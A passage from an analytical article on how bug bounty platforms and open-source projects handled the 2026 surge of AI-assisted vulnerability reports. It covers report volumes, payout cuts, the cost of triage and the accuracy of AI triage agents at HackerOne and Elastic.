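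Curl was also unusual in how sharply its report volume rose. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures showing that, over the same year, other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Rails and Node.js, stayed flat or declined slightly. Node.js later received over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than its team could handle. The team began requiring a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of a reporter's track record, while allowing newcomers a few submissions.

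Curl briefly took reports through GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without a bounty. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the slop had gone and that reports had increased in both number and quality. Later, in *The pressure*, he counted more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025. Halfway through a release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a project record. All the vulnerabilities of the last few years were of low or medium severity, but each needed a patch and a public advisory. Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about how many hours he was working.

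Better AI models probably explain why so many good reports arrived soon after the bounty ended, since the models were released in February, just before those reports came in. Removing the money may well have driven away people hoping for a quick reward, and reports did drop off at first, but that can't explain the good reports that followed.

### Bad reports at Bugcrowd, real ones at HackerOne

In March 2026, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. The company later attributed the growth almost entirely to low-quality submissions, with thin evidence and no real checking. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* described this as a fourfold rise in submissions, but a queue can grow much faster than submissions do. Suppose 1,000 reports are waiting, 1,000 arrive each week and analysts clear 1,000 a week. If arrivals roughly double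 to 2,100 a week and analysts still clear 1,000, the queue reaches 4,300 after three weeks.

Bad reports came from experienced researchers and AI developers as well as beginners. Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, said AI agents were misleading experienced researchers too, and that AI developers with fully automated submission systems were causing "absolute carnage."

HackerOne's figures for the same month look much better. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and chief technology officer, counted 46,947 submissions in March, up 76% in a year, with the valid share steady at roughly 25%. That implies about 11,700 valid reports, compared with 6,700 a year earlier. Critical and high-severity flaws made up 32% of the valid reports, up from the usual 26–28%.

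An average over the whole site can hide a surge in reports at particular programs. Tony Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage team, explained in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the surge had affected public programs more than private ones, because anyone with a tool can submit to them. Programs that cover open-source code were affected even more. Several people run similar AI scanners on the same code and report the same flaws, so even a real finding may be a duplicate.

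HackerOne's monthly and annual figures are hard to reconcile, though. HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, only about 9% more than in the previous edition. If each month from March to June had brought 11,700 valid reports, the other eight months would have averaged about 5,700, well below the previous year's average of 7,100. Many of the spring reports may still have been waiting for triage when HackerOne compiled the total, the two counts may define "valid" differently, or the valid share may have slipped after March.

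Volume certainly kept growing. HackerOne put the annual increase at 92% in June.

### What each kind of flood costs

The table compares the hypothetical program from the first section with two others. One is like Bugcrowd's worst weeks, with four times as many reports and none of the extra ones valid. The other is like HackerOne's March, with 76% more reports and the same share of them valid.

| | Reports | Valid | Bounties | Triage | Total | Cost per valid report |
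|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 | 25 | $25,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $1,400 |
| Four times the reports, no extra valid ones | 400 | 25 | $25,000 | $40,000 | $65,000 | $2,600 |
| 76% more reports, same valid share | 176 | 44 | $44,000 | $17,600 | $61,600 | $1,400 |

In the first flood, the customer spends an extra $30,000 and learns nothing new. In the second, it spends about the same, an extra $26,600, but learns of 19 more flaws at the same price per flaw as before. The second is a fair deal if the customer has the budget and can fix the flaws.

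Many customers can't fix valid reports as fast as they arrive. Rice found that organizations were fixing only about 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier. If the hypothetical program used to fix all 25, it would now fix about 30 of 44 and leave 14 open. HackerOne later reported that open valid reports rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, while the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62. That average covers only resolved reports, so the drop doesn't show that customers are keeping up.

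The invented example also assumes that convincing fakes are as easy to check as obvious ones. If each of the 300 extra reports took twice as long to check, as Stenberg's experience suggests some would, triage would cost $70,000 and each valid report would cost $3,800.

### Programs that stopped paying or paid less

Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, "temporarily suspended" its bounties because of AI-generated reports that described no legitimate flaw. It still checks reports and fixes valid flaws, and Techzine reported that reports sent before April 22 would keep the old terms. Suspending payment reduces the temptation to send junk, but it also removes a reason for a skilled hacker to spend a month on Nextcloud instead of on a company that pays.

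GitHub tried to keep the skilled hackers. In May 2026, GitHub said it welcomed AI tools but would insist on a working proof of concept, and it replaced cash with branded merchandise for some low-risk findings. Two months later, GitHub (2026) split the program in two:

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
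| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The public program had previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A newcomer may send up to four reports before they must meet a track-record requirement, and one critical finding is enough to qualify for the higher rates. That is better than shutting strangers out, but an unknown hacker's first critical flaw earns a third of what an invited researcher would get for it.

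Bugcrowd made submitting harder instead. It introduced identity checks for some programs, slowed submissions from accounts with poor records, and banned accounts that sent ten or more invalid reports.

HackerOne also suspended a program, as press reports claim, but those reports need a correction. The program was the Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded scheme for open-source software that had paid curl's bounties for years. HackerOne (2026) paused new submissions on March 27 because people using AI were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and it did not mention slop. The scheme paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and disclosed, so invented ones should not have qualified. HackerOne's customers kept their own bounty programs.

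### Slower answers and smaller payments

Hackers complained about slow replies and disputed severity ratings well before this surge, and a longer queue makes the wait longer. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, reported that HackerOne paid a hacker at a drastically reduced rate for a flaw submitted to the Internet Bug Bounty months earlier. The scheme had cut rewards for critical flaws by more than 75%. When HackerOne paused the scheme, it had promised that existing submissions would go through review and payment "without disruption." GitHub and Nextcloud, by contrast, honored their old terms for reports already in the queue.

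Sprague was more positive about pay in November. She told Zorz that paying for valid findings still works when researchers use AI, and pointed to the 26% rise in payouts in the first half of the year. But reports rose faster. If valid reports grew 76% in the same period, the average payment per valid report would have fallen by about 28% (1.26 ÷ 1.76 ≈ 0.72). The actual fall was probably smaller, because the surge in reports only began in February and some programs don't pay until they have fixed a flaw.

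According to Computing, Sprague had earlier warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright, because HackerOne was seeing better ones. The curl case supports her view. A program that rejected every report that involved AI would now lose many of its best ones, so it has to judge each report by its content.

### What Hai does with a report

Hai is HackerOne's AI assistant for sorting reports, which Mickos expected AI to help with. In the beta test that began in February 2024, Hai read a vulnerability report and produced text for the people handling it. For the online shop's review form, it could summarize the hacker's report, suggest how to stop the form from running code and draft a reply. It could also write a scanner template, a small file that a scanning program uses to look for the same flaw on the shop's other sites. None of this establishes whether the flaw is real, so a person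 still had to follow the hacker's steps to check.

One customer said in a testimonial that Hai had cut its work from 20 minutes to 5, but other customers may not save as much. If triage costs did fall by three-quarters, the savings would offset a fourfold flood of worthless reports, and the cost per valid report in the second row of the table would drop from $2,600 back to $1,400.

Hai now does more of the triage itself. When a report arrives, Hai's agents classify it, compare it with earlier reports to find duplicates and help check whether the flaw is real. Another agent flags urgent reports for escalation. A separate routing system picks an analyst based on the analyst's skills, the severity of the flaw and the hacker's record. Lee said nine manual steps had become one in some cases.

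Lee said the aim was to free people for "judgment calls that only humans can make." Rice said that Hai works alongside HackerOne's human analysts and that the customer still decides what to fix.

AI sorting can still miss real flaws if nobody rechecks the reports it sets aside, and there are enough reports for even a small error rate to matter. If the AI set aside half of March's reports, about 23,500, and 1% of those described real flaws, about 235 real findings would be missed that month.

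### Elastic's agent and the other 15%

Elastic, a search software company, has published much more detail about its own triage agent in *Agents vs. agents*. The company built the agent because its HackerOne program received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, and a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical one. The agent costs about $2 per report.

A language model first works out what the report claims, who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person would gain anything they didn't already have. A second review scores the flaw before it is given the first analysis, to avoid copying its mistakes. If the two results fundamentally conflict, the report goes straight to a person. If the claim looks testable, the system tries the attack on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. An engineer then makes the final decision.

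The model also needs information about Elastic's products. Some of them fetch data from other servers on request, which looks like a flaw to an outsider but is often intentional. Splunk, which built a similar tool, also found that product knowledge mattered more than a better model.

The agent agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. Agreement can be high even when an agent misses real flaws, because most reports are bad. On a site where one report in four is valid, a program that rejected every report would agree with the engineers 75% of the time.

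It matters whether the other 15%, about 115 of the 764 reports, were real flaws that the agent rejected or bad reports that it accepted. Elastic doesn't give that split, but it gives two figures for a smaller sample of 300. The agent was right 84% of the time, and engineers had accepted 68% of the reports that it accepted. If a quarter of that sample was valid, then for every 100 reports the agent caught 17 of the 25 real flaws, missed 8 and wrongly accepted 8 other reports. The split among the 764 could be quite different, since Elastic chose the sample to cover different kinds of reports.

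A bad report that gets past the agent wastes up to an hour of an engineer's time and a few dollars of computing, but a real flaw that the agent rejects could stay open until an attacker finds it. When Elastic tested the agent on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, the agent was too quick to reject reports of cross-site scripting, the kind of flaw in the shop's review form. Elastic then adjusted it.

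Elastic argues that such errors affect efficiency but not safety, because a human reviews every report before anyone acts on it. That would be true only if the engineers judged each report for themselves.

It is hard to judge a report afresh after reading a confident verdict on it. Elastic itself found that the way a report frames a flaw is the biggest source of wrong decisions, for both people and AI, and the agent's summary adds its own framing.

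The company says it is not comfortable letting AI close reports on its own. Yet Elastic's agent receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has already passed, so the 85% leaves out any reports of real flaws that HackerOne's AI filtered out.
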